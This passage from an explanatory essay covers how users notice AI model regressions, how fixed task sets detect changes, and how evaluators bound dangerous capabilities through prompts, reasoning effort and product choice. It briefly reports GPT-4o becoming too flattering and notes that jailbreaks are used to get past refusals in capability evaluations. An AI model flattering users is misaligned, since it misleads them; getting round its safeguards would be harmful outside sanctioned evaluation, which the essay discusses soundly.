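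Users' theories about motive were less reliable than their descriptions. On April 16, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported suspicions that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to cut costs or free computing power for Mythos, another of its models. Anthropic denied this. The users were partly right about the first change, since Anthropic had deliberately given up some quality for speed and lower usage, and had announced this in the product. Outsiders can't check whether a shortage of computing power played any part. The same suspicion had come up during the winter-break episode, when Semafor noted that a lazier chatbot would save OpenAI money, but a company's motive for a change isn't evidence that it made one.

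A more recent case remains unresolved. In *We notice the abnormal regression in behavior from the models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complain that GPT-5.5 now stops at minor problems instead of fixing them. One suspects that OpenAI is making the model worse so that GPT-5.6 will look better. Another posted usage records and believes they show smaller models answering some of the requests. A third asks whether the person complaining has started giving the model more ambitious tasks. This explanation is easy to overlook because people tend to ask more of a model as they come to trust it, and it will then fail more often even if it hasn't changed.

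Engineers could test possible causes of the problem with Claude, but not the cause proposed in the winter theory. People described a real problem in both cases, and Claude's users were not better observers. Their reports included specific examples that engineers could try to reproduce, and Anthropic had records of what it had changed and when. It could undo each change and see whether the problem went away. The cause proposed in the winter theory was hidden in the training data, and nobody could switch it off.

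A user without access to a company's records can still check for changes in a model by rerunning a fixed set of tasks with the same settings. Yang and Li caught the sudden drop in accuracy on one service this way. James Zou, who helped document changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, told CIO Dive that a sudden change in a model's behavior or output format could break the software built on it. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks would give developers some warning.

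Some faults attract few complaints because they look like good service. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The participants readily noticed false claims of authority, biased answers and intrusive questions, but often missed flattery and long-windedness. Users normally have no neutral reply for comparison, so they probably miss more in everyday use. A sudden increase in flattery can still be obvious, as when OpenAI had to change GPT-4o's system prompt in 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

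People may also miss an error when the answer seems well supported. In the Copilot interviews, many participants treated a citation as a reason not to check further. One who did check had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The link led to a training course with "thyme" in its name, which was about talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was probably right because it sounded logical.

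### Measuring what a model can do

Companies and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before deciding what safeguards they need. If an evaluator tries only a few hand-written prompts, the result is a lower limit on what the model can do. Let $a(p)$ be the model's true accuracy with prompt $p$, and let $S$ be the set of prompts the evaluator tries. Then

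$$\max_{p \in S} a(p) \;\le\; \max_{p} a(p).$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy with the best possible prompt, which nobody knows. Trying more prompts can raise the left-hand side but cannot lower it.

The inequality applies only to true accuracy, because selection noise can inflate measured scores. A prompt can also raise true accuracy without revealing more of the model's ability. The ban on "unknown" may have done this in part. An evaluator therefore needs a separate test set and should read some of the answers.

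How much a better prompt improves on a plain one varies widely. An evaluator who stopped at the first prompt would have missed most of what Claude Haiku 4.5 could do on Big-Bench Hard, while no optimizer improved GPT-5.6 Luna's results on chess puzzles. Haiku's problem was probably the form of its answers, and an evaluator can often spot this kind of problem by reading a few failures.

One can reasonably argue that we have little left to learn about strong models by rewording their prompts. Optimizers have found few clear gains on models that reason at length, and Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt without a measurable loss. Melcer and colleagues also found little benefit from longer searches, with accuracy on the training questions about the same after 100 steps as after the first ten. They suggest that current models write a fairly complex prompt at the first attempt, whereas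 the older models used in OPRO kept improving their prompts over many steps.

If so, an evaluator may get much of the benefit by asking a good model to improve the prompt once. In Melcer and colleagues' experiments, this significantly raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic, even though Claude hadn't seen any failed answers. It didn't help on the logic puzzles, but feedback on failed answers did. A single rewrite is a better baseline than the original prompt, but it can miss problems that only show up in the answers.

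Wording is hardest to ignore when evaluators test for dangerous abilities, because a model may refuse to show them. A refusal scores zero even if the model has the ability. Jailbreaks can get around refusals, but Souly and colleagues found that many also make the answers worse, so the score may still be too low. People and programs tend to find different jailbreaks, which is a reason to use both. A developer can avoid much of the problem by giving evaluators a version of the model without its safeguards.

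A model's settings can affect its output as much as the wording of the prompt. Anthropic writes that models generally produce better output the longer they think, and in its tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort than at high. Most Claude Code users kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. An evaluator who accepts the default therefore measures what most users get. To measure the most a model can do, the evaluator has to raise the effort and the output limit.

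Test results also depend on which product the evaluator uses. The faults of spring 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, the service through which developers send requests directly to the model. An evaluator who used the API in late March would not have seen that the model kept losing its reasoning in Claude Code. A safety test of a chatbot may also stop being valid when the company edits the system prompt, which xAI did several times in one week.

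A low score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports how hard they tried to raise it. The UK AI Security Institute does this for jailbreaks when it reports how many hours an expert needed to find one. Tests of ability could do the equivalent by reporting the number of prompts, the search method, the reasoning effort, and the exact product and date. A failure on five hand-written prompts at the default reasoning effort is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a failure after thousands of guided attempts at the highest effort.
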